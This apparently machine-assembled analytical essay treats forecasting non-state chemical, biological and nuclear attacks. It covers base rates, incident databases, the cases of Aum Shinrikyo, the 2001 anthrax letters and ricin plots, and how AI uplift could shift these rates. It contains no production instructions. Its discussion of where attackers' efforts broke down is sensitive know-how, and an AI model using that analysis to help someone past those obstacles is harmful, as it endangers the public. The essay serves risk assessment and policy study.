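# Base Rates and Sudden Capability Change in Estimating Catastrophic Weapons Misuse

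## What a base rate is and how a capability jump threatens it

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can in principle kill thousands of people at once. Non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, have tried for decades to kill that many people with them and have almost always failed. A forecaster estimating the probability of such an attack next year would normally start from that record. But AI systems can now answer technical questions that used to require a trained specialist, and researchers, companies and intelligence services disagree about how much of the record still applies.

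In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American terrorism analyst Peter Bergen attributes two groups' failures with chemical weapons to high barriers to entry. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The Islamic State at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's, but made only weak mustard agent. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably lower these barriers.

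Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, was more guarded in October 2026. He said many terrorists of the past 25 years would have loved to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but "that hasn't been easy for them to achieve" (LBC, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). He said AI might make fairly unsophisticated people more capable if its safeguards fail, but called that risk "not yet manifest".

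### Base rate, reference class and exposure

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate of how likely the event is now. To calculate it, they count the events in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and divide by the exposure, which can be measured in years, person-years, active groups or attempts.

In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working on a team that was writing a textbook. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared, and Seymour guessed that about 40 percent had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The similar teams are the reference class, the projects started are the exposure, and 40 percent is the base rate of failure. Measuring exposure in project-years gives a different rate from the same facts. Suppose each project runs for eight years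 unless it fails, with the same chance of failure each year. The base rate is then about 6 percent per project-year. Readers who overlook the units will think the two figures disagree.

People often use "base rate" loosely to mean "reference class" or "prior probability", as the Metaculus forecasting platform's guide *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* notes. A prior is what a forecaster believes before seeing new evidence. It may begin from a base rate, but Kahneman could reasonably have started lower than 40 percent if he had good grounds to think his team was more capable than the others.

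The harder problem is deciding which past cases count as similar. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, points out that this choice depends on a prior idea of similarity and that no clear rule settles it. For a biological attack, the reference class might be all terrorist attacks, all plots involving a biological agent, or only plots by groups with trained scientists. The narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares ways of setting limits on AI capability, puts the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at "effectively zero in the modern era" and adds that the few known cases differ widely in actor, agent and method of delivery.

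Exposure matters just as much when the count is zero. Fifty years without a success is weak evidence of difficulty if nobody tried and much stronger evidence if two hundred competent groups tried and all failed, but the rate per year is zero in both cases.

### What a constant yearly rate assumes

The simplest way to forecast from a historical record is to assume a constant yearly rate, usually written λ (lambda). If events occur independently at that rate, the expected number in *t* years is λ*t*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At a rate of one event per fifty years, the chance of at least one event is about 2 percent in the next year and about 18 percent in the next decade.

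The calculation holds only if the overall rate of weapons misuse is the same in future years as in past ones. The factors that determine this rate include how many people try, what they are able to do, how often the police catch them first, and how exposed their targets are. These factors can change without invalidating the estimate, as long as the changes cancel out.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) are unusually open about this in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*. They fitted statistical models to 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and estimated an 11 to 35 percent probability of at least one attack as large as 9/11 in that period. To forecast the following decade, they made a "strong assumption of stationarity", meaning that the properties of the process behind the attacks would not change over time. They think this assumption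 is unlikely to be accurate in the long term, because technology, population, culture and geopolitics all change. The forecast also assumes that counter-terrorism will remain roughly as effective as it was in the past, because the database includes only attacks that were not prevented.

Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied widely with one input, the number of deadly attacks worldwide each year. With about 400 attacks a year, their models gave a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack the size of 9/11. The chance rose to 19 to 46 percent with 2,000 attacks a year, and to 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. All three scenarios assumed the same spread of attack sizes.

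The assumption held up reasonably well over the period Clauset and Woodard studied. When they used only data from before 9/11, they got a similar hazard. This gives some support to the assumption for terrorism as a whole, but much less for chemical and biological attacks, which were rare at every size in their data.

When data are thin, a forecaster can add cases by using a longer record. But Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021) observe in *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* that the longer the span, the more likely it is that some major disruption, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 or COVID-19, has altered the relationships within it. A forecaster who goes back to 1900 for more cases therefore also includes decades that may have little in common with the next one.

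### Capability jumps, continuous improvement and structural breaks

A capability jump is a gain in what actors can do that is large compared with the previous trend. Fast but continuous improvement can produce the same total gain without departing from the trend. A structural break is a change in the process that generates events, after which the old rate no longer describes that process. Discussions of AI and weapons often conflate these, although only a structural break concerns events rather than abilities.

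Economists have the most developed account of structural breaks. In the model that Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, survey, the data fall into successive regimes, at least some of the coefficients differ from one regime to the next, and the analyst does not know the dates of the breaks in advance. The plainest version has a flat average within each regime:

*y*ₜ = μⱼ + *u*ₜ

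Here *y*ₜ is the observation at time *t*, μⱼ is the average in regime *j*, and *u*ₜ is noise. The analyst picks the break dates that minimize the squared errors. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) applies this version to vehicle registrations in New Zealand and notes that finding a shift in the level does not identify its cause. It also requires at least ten months of data in every segment. That is easy to meet with car registrations, but attacks that happen once in a generation provide too little data, so a break in their rate could be years old before it showed up in the counts.

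The yearly rate of successful attacks is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Capability jump, same number of attempts | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Capability jump, attempts fall by nine-tenths | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
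| No change in capability, twenty times the attempts | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Chance of success grows 26% a year for ten years | 10 | 0.1% rising to 1% | 0.01 rising to 0.1 |

If the chance that an attempt succeeds jumps tenfold, the old base rate becomes ten times too low if people keep trying as often as before, but stays accurate if attempts fall to a tenth of their earlier number. In the last row, the rate changes gradually, and after ten years the old average is wrong by a factor of ten. A model with one constant rate before a break and another after it would also describe that history badly.

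The rate of terrorist attacks has risen sharply before without any new weapon to explain it. In Clauset and Woodard's data, deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, about twentyfold, and much of the increase came from the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8 percent, so by that measure attacks were no deadlier than before.

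Conversely, a jump in capability may leave the rate of attacks unchanged, depending on what attackers choose to do. In August 2026, as Bergen recounts, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which were not pathogens and could be used to kill disease-causing bacteria. That is a striking gain for a well-equipped laboratory, but terrorists tend to stay with methods that are accessible and reliable. The gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, roughly ten times the toll of the 2001 anthrax letters. However, terrorists do adopt new tools once they are easy to use. The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though none of this involved CBRN weapons.

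Gradual improvement in capability could also cause a sudden change in the rate of misuse. If an attacker must get past several obstacles, steady progress against all of them may have no visible effect until the attacker can get past the last one.

### Uplift, and who receives it

Uplift is how much a tool increases an actor's chance of success compared with what was already available. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses internet access as the baseline and reports that, as of late 2024, a US commission on biotechnology had concluded that AI models did not meaningfully add to the risk from existing sources of information. The models behind that conclusion are now about two years old. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) locates uplift in the individual steps of a known route to harm, some of which AI may make easier or more accessible. It found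 no credible claim at the time that AI had suggested a previously unknown route.

Uplift can be stated as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can rank people in opposite orders. If a novice's chance rises from 0.1 to 1 percent and an expert team's rises from 20 to 25 percent (invented figures again), the novice's chance has multiplied by ten and the team's by only 1.25, but the team has gained five percentage points and the novice only 0.9. Ratios are also harder to use in biology because nobody has measured the starting point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls the baseline "fundamentally counterfactual", since it is the chance an actor would have had if generative AI had never become available.

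So it matters who receives the uplift. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) focuses on novices outside government, whose lack of knowledge and practical skill has been a natural barrier to misuse. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, worries more about organisations that already have laboratories and scientists. She says AI amplifies existing expertise in those organisations and does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian. The AI developer Anthropic made a similar distinction in September 2026. In passages quoted by The Western Journal's report on Anthropic, the company judged its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated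 user with dangerous biological research. It said it could not give the same assurance about its current models, but this describes only what the company can rule out and does not estimate the size of the uplift.

States and non-state actors therefore need separate rates. They differ in resources and in their reasons for holding back. Some attackers are hard to classify. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins was a non-state actor because he acted for no government, but he worked for a government as a biological weapons researcher and had access to highly secure laboratories. His case is weak evidence of what a self-taught group could do, but excluding it would remove one of the few deadly biological attacks from an already tiny reference class.

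### Attempts, successes and mass-casualty events

An "attack" can mean several things, and their rates may differ by orders of magnitude. Some cases are only attempts, such as those Bergen describes of several would-be terrorists who tried to make the toxin ricin but never deployed it. Al-Qaeda in Iraq exploded chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the former CIA officer who led operations against the network recalled that the blast killed the victims and the chlorine killed nobody. A database of chemical attacks would include these bombs, but a study of deaths from chemical agents would not. Aum's subway attack killed 13 people with a nerve agent, which is still far short of what most people mean by mass destruction.

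*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* expresses risk as the product *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm if it does. Analysts can check all three against observed data for cyberattacks and correct a bad guess, but they mostly cannot do this for biological attacks. A statement such as "AI doubles the risk" is hard to interpret without knowing what doubled. Twice as many failed plots would not change the death toll, while twice the chance of success, with everything else unchanged, would double the expected toll.

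### Two simple positions

One position is that the record settles the question. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) came closest to it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that more states and terrorist groups would have achieved satisfactory results if biological weapons were simple to develop. In their view, the skill to handle living organisms through long trial and error is a greater barrier than obtaining the material, and information alone does not supply that skill. They expected that AI as it then stood would not increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years, though they warned against apathy. As a general claim, the position holds only if attempts become no more common and the people likely to make them become hardly more likely to succeed.

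The opposing view is that the record is irrelevant because it covers people who lacked the help now available. Bergen does not go that far, but he ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". In its strongest form, the view is that we can learn nothing from the failures of Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State about a group that starts today. That would be true only if AI now provides what those groups lacked, or if enough else has changed since then to make their experience useless as a guide.

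## How often weapons of mass destruction have been built and used

More governments and groups have taken an interest in weapons of mass destruction than have tried to get them, and fewer still have succeeded. Even fewer have used the weapons they got, and only states have killed thousands of people with them.

### States

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and all but South Africa, which dismantled its own, still have them. They have been used in only one war, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and killed more than 100,000 people. Nuclear programmes are the easiest to count because they need large facilities and have usually led to a test explosion.

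Chemical programmes are easier to hide. Eight states have declared stockpiles to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which reported in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. But declarations can be false or incomplete. Syria declared an arsenal in 2013, yet *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that its government used sarin repeatedly over five years of civil war.

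The count of biological programmes is the least certain. Leitenberg puts the US intelligence estimate since 2005–2006 at "perhaps six countries". He thinks programmes in Russia, Israel, Iran and China may still be running, while those in Iraq and South Africa have ended. Frischknecht recounts in *The History of Biological Warfare* that biological agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century wars, mainly in Japanese attacks on China. Smaller cases include German preparations for biological sabotage in 1915–1916, described in *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks*. Righetti (2025) writes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s.

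| Weapon | State programmes | Best-documented use in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ten states have built weapons; nine have them now | United States against Japan, 1945 |
| Chemical | Eight states have declared stockpiles | First World War, 1915–1918; Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1936; Japan in China, 1937–1945; Egypt in Yemen, 1963–1967; Iraq against Iran, 1983–1988; Syria, from 2013 |
| Biological | Perhaps six active programmes, on the US estimate | German sabotage, 1915–1916; Japan in China, Second World War; Rhodesia, 1970s |

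The three programme counts measure different things (weapons built, stocks admitted, activity suspected), so nobody should add them up or compare them directly.

Secrecy has led outsiders to count both too few programmes and too many. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a programme that, by an estimate Righetti cites, cost about $35 billion, compared with $700 million for the American programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons that, as Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel, Iraq did not have.

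A non-state group could in principle skip the hard work by getting a weapon or a weapons scientist from a state. Leitenberg found no case of this in the biological programmes of the Soviet Union and Russia, Israel, Iran, China, Iraq or South Africa. A chemical weapon has reached a non-state group at least once, when the Russian chemist Leonid Rink passed a vial of an advanced nerve agent to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman.

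### Non-state actors

The fullest count of non-state cases comes from the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which the START research consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from public sources. *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Events range from abandoned plots to attacks that killed people. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The agent itself is known to have killed people in only 65 of the 284, and in another 28 it is unknown whether it did. The known deaths total 546 over 35 years, so no attack in the database is known to have killed 1,000 people.

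The biological part of the database is much smaller, with about 132 events, of which 28 were attacks or attempts. Around half of the 132 involved toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce and that cannot spread from person to person. Every biological attack in the database since 2011 has used a toxin. The database therefore contains very little about attacks that could start an epidemic.

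Righetti filtered the same database and found 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45 percent) succeeded. For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts succeeded, and for individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 (21 percent) did. Binder gives no total for acquisitions, so the 263 depends on Righetti's filtering. Binder counts 284 attacks, which is more than Righetti's 263 acquisitions (28 and 26 for biological agents), even though an attacker has to possess a weapon to use it. They worked from different editions of the database, which explains some of the gap. Some attackers may also have only believed they had a working agent, or nobody may have established whether they did. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* shows the public only some of the variables, so anyone who wants to settle the matter has to request the full data.

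Carus (1998) gives a longer but narrower history in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study for the US National Defense University that he revised until early 2001. He investigated 269 alleged cases of illicit biological activity in the twentieth century. Terrorists were the alleged perpetrators in 54, and he could confirm 27 of those. Thirteen of the 27 were threats or hoaxes. In six more the group had shown interest without acquiring anything, in three it had acquired an agent, and in five it had acquired one and used it or tried to.

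Only one of the five is known to have made anyone ill. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to make local people too sick to vote. About 751 people fell ill and nobody died.

| Stage | All CBRN, START, 1990–2024 | Biological, START, 1990–2024 | Biological, terrorists only, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, plot or attempt | 593 | about 132 | 14 |
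| Acquired an agent | 263 of 581 | 26 of 130 | 8 |
| Used it or tried to | 284 | 28 | 5 |
| Killed a thousand or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The acquisition figures in the first two columns are Righetti's, the other START figures are Binder's, and the last column is from Carus. Righetti also uses Carus's data, and gets an acquisition rate of 57 percent (8 of 14 cases). Those 14 cases exclude threats and hoaxes, and including them lowers the rate to 30 percent. Excluding them makes sense for estimating how often a serious effort succeeds, but an empty threat may also come from someone who tried to acquire a weapon and failed.

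### Why the totals differ

Published counts of biological cases differ severalfold, mostly because their definitions differ. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, found 123 biological events among 565 in an earlier edition of the START database, covering 1990 to 2020. The 123 include abandoned and foiled plots, so treating them all as attacks would overstate the number of attacks more than fourfold.

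Two searches of another source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave totals much closer to Binder's 28. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological events among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* stops at 2018, excludes ambiguous cases, and counts 31 biological events.

The death counts differ for another reason. Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths, while Binder reports 546 over a longer period. Tin and colleagues count all fatalities, but Binder counts only people who died from the agent, so people killed by the blast of a chlorine bomb probably appear only in the higher figure. Binder's figure is the better one for a forecaster who wants to know how lethal the agents are.

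A dataset's start date can matter just as much. Tin and colleagues found 59 injuries from biological agents in data beginning in 1990. If the data had begun in 1984, the Rajneeshee attack alone would have raised that count to 810.

The START event database excludes purely criminal cases, although criminals face much the same technical obstacles as terrorists. Binder's team has begun a separate database of criminal cases, which so far has 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Those events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. In a further database of individual perpetrators, 12 people carried out plots that killed five or more, with 203 deaths in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Estimates of what untrained people can do therefore omit the deadliest examples if they use only terrorist cases.

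Older databases also contain many more hoaxes. The Monterey Institute's database had 175 entries for 1999 alone, according to the *WMD Terrorism Chronology*, whereas START averages 17 events a year. Hoaxes are the most likely explanation for the difference, because 137 of the 180 cases Carus confirmed across all types of perpetrator were threats or hoaxes, most of them from the 1990s.

How hard researchers look also affects the count. When Carus began, he thought only three of 12 terrorist cases had occurred in the 1990s. By the 2001 revision, he counted 19 of 27. He took this as a sign of growing interest in biological agents, and he may have been right, but recent cases are also much easier to find than old ones. He notes that nobody had tried to list all bioterrorism incidents in the open literature until 1995.

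A few groups account for a large part of the record. Binder traces the main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. China reported 24 events in 35 years, and 22 of them came from one group in 1998. The 593 events therefore reflect a much smaller number of independent decisions to pursue these weapons, and one new group with the same ambitions could change the yearly rate by itself. The yearly number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

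### Aum Shinrikyo

No non-state group other than Aum is known to have put similar resources into these weapons. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Iraq is thought to have spent $80 million on its biological programme, and South Africa $30 million. The sums may not be strictly comparable, but the cult was spending on the scale of a small state programme.

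Aum Shinrikyo got much further with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Leitenberg reports that the cult first made sarin in 1992–1993. It killed at least seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and released a hastily produced batch on the Tokyo subway the following March. Its biological attacks failed. Carus reports that the cult tried to spread biological agents, allegedly against the US Navy base at Yokosuka in one case, but he found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin.

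Analysts disagree about why the cult's biological weapons failed. Righetti mentions poor production conditions as a plausible cause of one failure. Leitenberg thinks that the cult never had organisms that could cause the diseases it intended, and that its staff were not competent to fix this.

He describes Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, as having a master's degree in virology and veterinary medicine but not being a microbiologist. Endo told two senior members that he had mastered a difficult laboratory procedure in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher in a professional laboratory had failed at the same procedure for six months and had to go abroad for training. The two members were a metallurgist and a physician with no role in the biological programme, and probably neither could have judged whether Endo was right. A university laboratory would soon have found out when others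 tried to use the result, but a secret group cannot easily ask outsiders to check its work.

If Leitenberg is right, Aum's failure is weaker evidence than people usually assume, because a group that never gets past the first obstacle reveals very little about later ones. A competent adviser, human or AI, might have told Endo that his material was useless. The cult might then have succeeded or failed at the next stage.

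Al-Qaeda's biological effort in Afghanistan also stopped early. According to Leitenberg, the group paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment and obtain a pathogen, which he failed to do. The man it put in charge of the work had a bachelor's degree and experience running routine medical tests. The conventional 9/11 plot was cheaper and far deadlier. According to figures Righetti cites, it cost about $900,000 in inflation-adjusted terms and killed nearly 3,000 people.

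### The 2001 anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress in the autumn of 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel that the letters, which included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", helped persuade President Bush that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit.

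Bruce Ivins, the government researcher whom the FBI held responsible, died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case against him.

Leitenberg calls the 2001 anthrax letters the one outstanding exception in 25 years of failed or trivial attempts, and complains that few analysts include them when they discuss terrorists. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent them, his job gave him the training, working laboratory and access to a dangerous pathogen that Aum lacked. Because he sent only small quantities by post, the death toll of five may reflect his choice of method more than his capability.

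The two cases failed to become catastrophes for different reasons. Aum wanted to kill on a huge scale but could not. The risk from groups like it was therefore capability-limited, meaning it was low mainly because those who try fail. The risk from insiders like Ivins is intent-limited, meaning it is low mainly because hardly anyone tries. Technical help from AI would matter much more for groups like Aum than for insiders, who already know how to do the work. Binder's data fit this distinction between groups and insiders, since he finds that sophisticated pursuit of biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders.

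### Ricin plots

Ricin, a toxin, is the most common biological agent among non-state actors and features in 51 of the 123 biological events that Tin and colleagues counted. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen describes ricin plots by Kamel Bourgass, an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain, in 2003 and by an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying material for making ricin and was linked to Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghanistan-based affiliate. None of the three deployed a weapon.

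Leitenberg dismisses all the reported al-Qaeda plots in Europe, including the ricin cases in Britain and France, as spurious or trivial. That seems a fair judgement of the danger they posed. But a base rate should include even inept attempts, and the Gujarat arrest shows that people with professional training are still making attempts.

Plots that end in arrest are hard to score. They count as attempts that did not lead to an attack, but an arrest doesn't show whether the plotter would have succeeded with another six months. If police usually intervene early, a low success rate is partly a measure of policing, and worse policing would raise it even if the plotters learned nothing.

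### How many attempts are missing

Ricin is also the best test of how complete the public record is. Righetti finds about eight publicly known ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was more than ten a year, over thirty times as high.

The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because some people who intend to make ricin never begin. But 0.3 a year is too low even on open sources alone. Binder mentions five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012, which is about 0.4 a year against a single target. His criminal database contains about 20 ricin events, most of them from one decade. If the American share of these is 62 percent, as in the whole database, there was a little over one American ricin event a year. Adding criminal cases accounts for some of the difference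 between the two figures. The remaining factor of roughly ten depends on what the specialists have seen or heard, and no public data can confirm it.

Attempts can go unrecorded. Righetti notes that local authorities in the United States have no general duty to report a foiled plot that appears to be ideological, and law enforcement may choose not to publicise a case. Reporting in other countries is often less complete. Of the 541 individual perpetrators START has identified, 187 operated in the United States, and Binder thinks the main reason for this large share is probably that American courts are relatively open.

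Some plotters also give up before anyone notices. Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan before police stopped them. If the bomb had gone off, the earlier chemical plan might never have been discovered. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers had looked into CBRN weapons first, but he cannot show it.

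When failed attempts go unreported, attempts look rarer than they are and more likely to succeed. Righetti counts 48 individuals who sought biological agents, of whom 10 succeeded and 38 failed. If every success became public but only some of the failures did, then more than 48 individuals tried, and the true success rate was below 10 in 48.

| Share of failures on record | Actual attempts | Actual acquisition rate | Acquisitions |
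|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 21% | 10 |
| Half | 86 | 12% | 10 |
| One in ten | 390 | 2.6% | 10 |
| One in thirty | 1,150 | 0.9% | 10 |

The last column, acquisitions, is the same in every row. A forecaster who needs only the number of acquisitions per year can take it directly from the record, because the missing failures don't affect it. Errors arise when the attempt rate and the success rate come from different sources. For example, multiplying a specialist's estimate of 390 attempts by the database's 21 percent success rate would predict 81 acquisitions instead of 10.

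Successes can also be missing from the record. Carus points out that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if the outbreak looks natural. The first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared 13 years after it happened. Someone who acquires an agent and never uses it may leave no public trace. If many such cases exist, the true number of acquisitions is above 10, and the true rate may be higher than the rate in the table. Righetti expects the bias towards recorded successes to be the stronger one. That seems right for attacks, since victims are hard to overlook, but it is less obvious for secret acquisitions.

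How much AI could increase the number of acquisitions depends heavily on the number of hidden failures. Suppose a new tool raised everyone's chance of acquiring an agent by ten percentage points. That would mean about 5 more acquisitions over the period if 48 people were trying, and 39 more if 390 were.

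## Turning a short or empty record into an annual probability

In the 80 years since the Second World War, no terrorist or criminal has deliberately started an epidemic that spread from person to person, as far as anyone knows. The Rajneeshees' salmonella outbreak does not count because the victims caught it from restaurant food. Zero events divided by 80 years gives a rate of zero, which is unusable as an annual probability because it implies that such an attack can never happen.

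Medicine and engineering have produced most of the methods for estimating a rate from an empty record. Surgeons face this problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no deaths or complications that such a record does not mean a complication will never occur.

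### The highest rate that fits the record

At a constant yearly rate λ, the number of events in *t* years follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ*t*). The higher the rate, the less likely a long quiet period becomes. The "rule of three" finds the rate at which a quiet period of this length would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *t* ≈ 3/*t*

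For 80 years without an event, this gives about 3.7 percent a year. The rule also works for separate trials, such as patients or plots. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it by setting (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance of *n* trials without an event when each has probability θ, equal to 5 percent. When θ is small, the solution is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 trials.

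The 3.7 percent figure is an upper bound. If the true annual rate were higher, the chance of 80 years without an event would be less than one in twenty. The true rate could also be a thousand times lower, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one value below the bound to another.

### Single estimates

To get a single estimate, a forecaster needs a prior. The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any data arrive. After *s* events in *n* trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial, 80 years without an event give a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2 percent, for the next year. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow than they would be from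 the formula alone.

The gamma-Poisson update is more flexible. The forecaster describes the unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. They work like *a* imaginary events in *b* imaginary years. After *x* real events in *t* real years, the new mean is

(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*)

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that sets *a* to one half and *b* to zero, which gives 0.5/80, or 0.6 percent a year. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) explains that he chose one half so that the answers would be compatible whether someone estimates the number of events per year or the number of years between events. A prior that is flat for the rate is not flat for the waiting time, so two analysts who both used flat priors to express ignorance could disagree just because one estimated the rate and the other the waiting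 time.

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose a formula that needs no prior. Their estimate, about 2/(5*n*) or 0.5 percent here, minimizes the largest expected error.

| Method | Calculation | Result | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | ln 20 / 80 | 3.7% | The highest rate at which 80 quiet years would still have a 5% chance |
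| Laplace | 1 / 82 | 1.2% | The chance of an event next year, if every probability was equally likely beforehand |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 / 80 | 0.6% | The average rate, after starting from a prior that favours low rates |
| Quigley and colleagues | 2 / (5 × 80) | 0.5% | One figure that limits the worst expected error |

The last three estimates differ by more than a factor of two although they use the same data. With no events, the gamma-Poisson mean is *a*/(*b* + *t*), so doubling *a* doubles the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that priors meant to be neutral can push the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. They also point out that the usual neutral priors for a probability put half their weight on values above 50 percent. In the epidemic case, such a prior would assume an even chance that terrorists cause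 an epidemic in most years, which nobody believed in 1945.

The estimates also look more precise than they are. With the Jeffreys prior, the 90 percent credible interval runs from about 0.002 percent to 2.4 percent a year, a thousandfold range.

### Using outside knowledge

Winkler and colleagues propose to fix this by putting real knowledge into the prior. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent (0.15 percent). But if doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95 percent sure that it is no more than five times as risky, the estimate after the same 167 patients falls to 0.022 percent. Biological attacks have no comparable known risk to start from, so this kind of prior would rest mostly on expert judgement.

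A forecaster may also suspect that the event cannot happen under present conditions. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes Jeffreys's proposal to set aside part of the prior for such extreme cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that nobody outside government could have started an epidemic in this period, and uses Laplace's flat prior for the rest. After 80 years without such an epidemic, the chance that it was impossible rises to 90 percent, and the estimate for next year is 0.12 percent, compared with 1.2 percent under the flat prior alone. The chance of impossibility rises this much partly because the flat prior puts most of its weight on high rates, which a few years without an epidemic are enough to rule out. Even if such an epidemic was impossible, that conclusion applies only while the obstacles stay in place.

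### When a cautious number misleads

Using the upper bound in a further calculation can understate a danger, even though it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a maximum false-positive rate of 3/13,000, which put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8 percent. Using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice put it at 5.3 percent.

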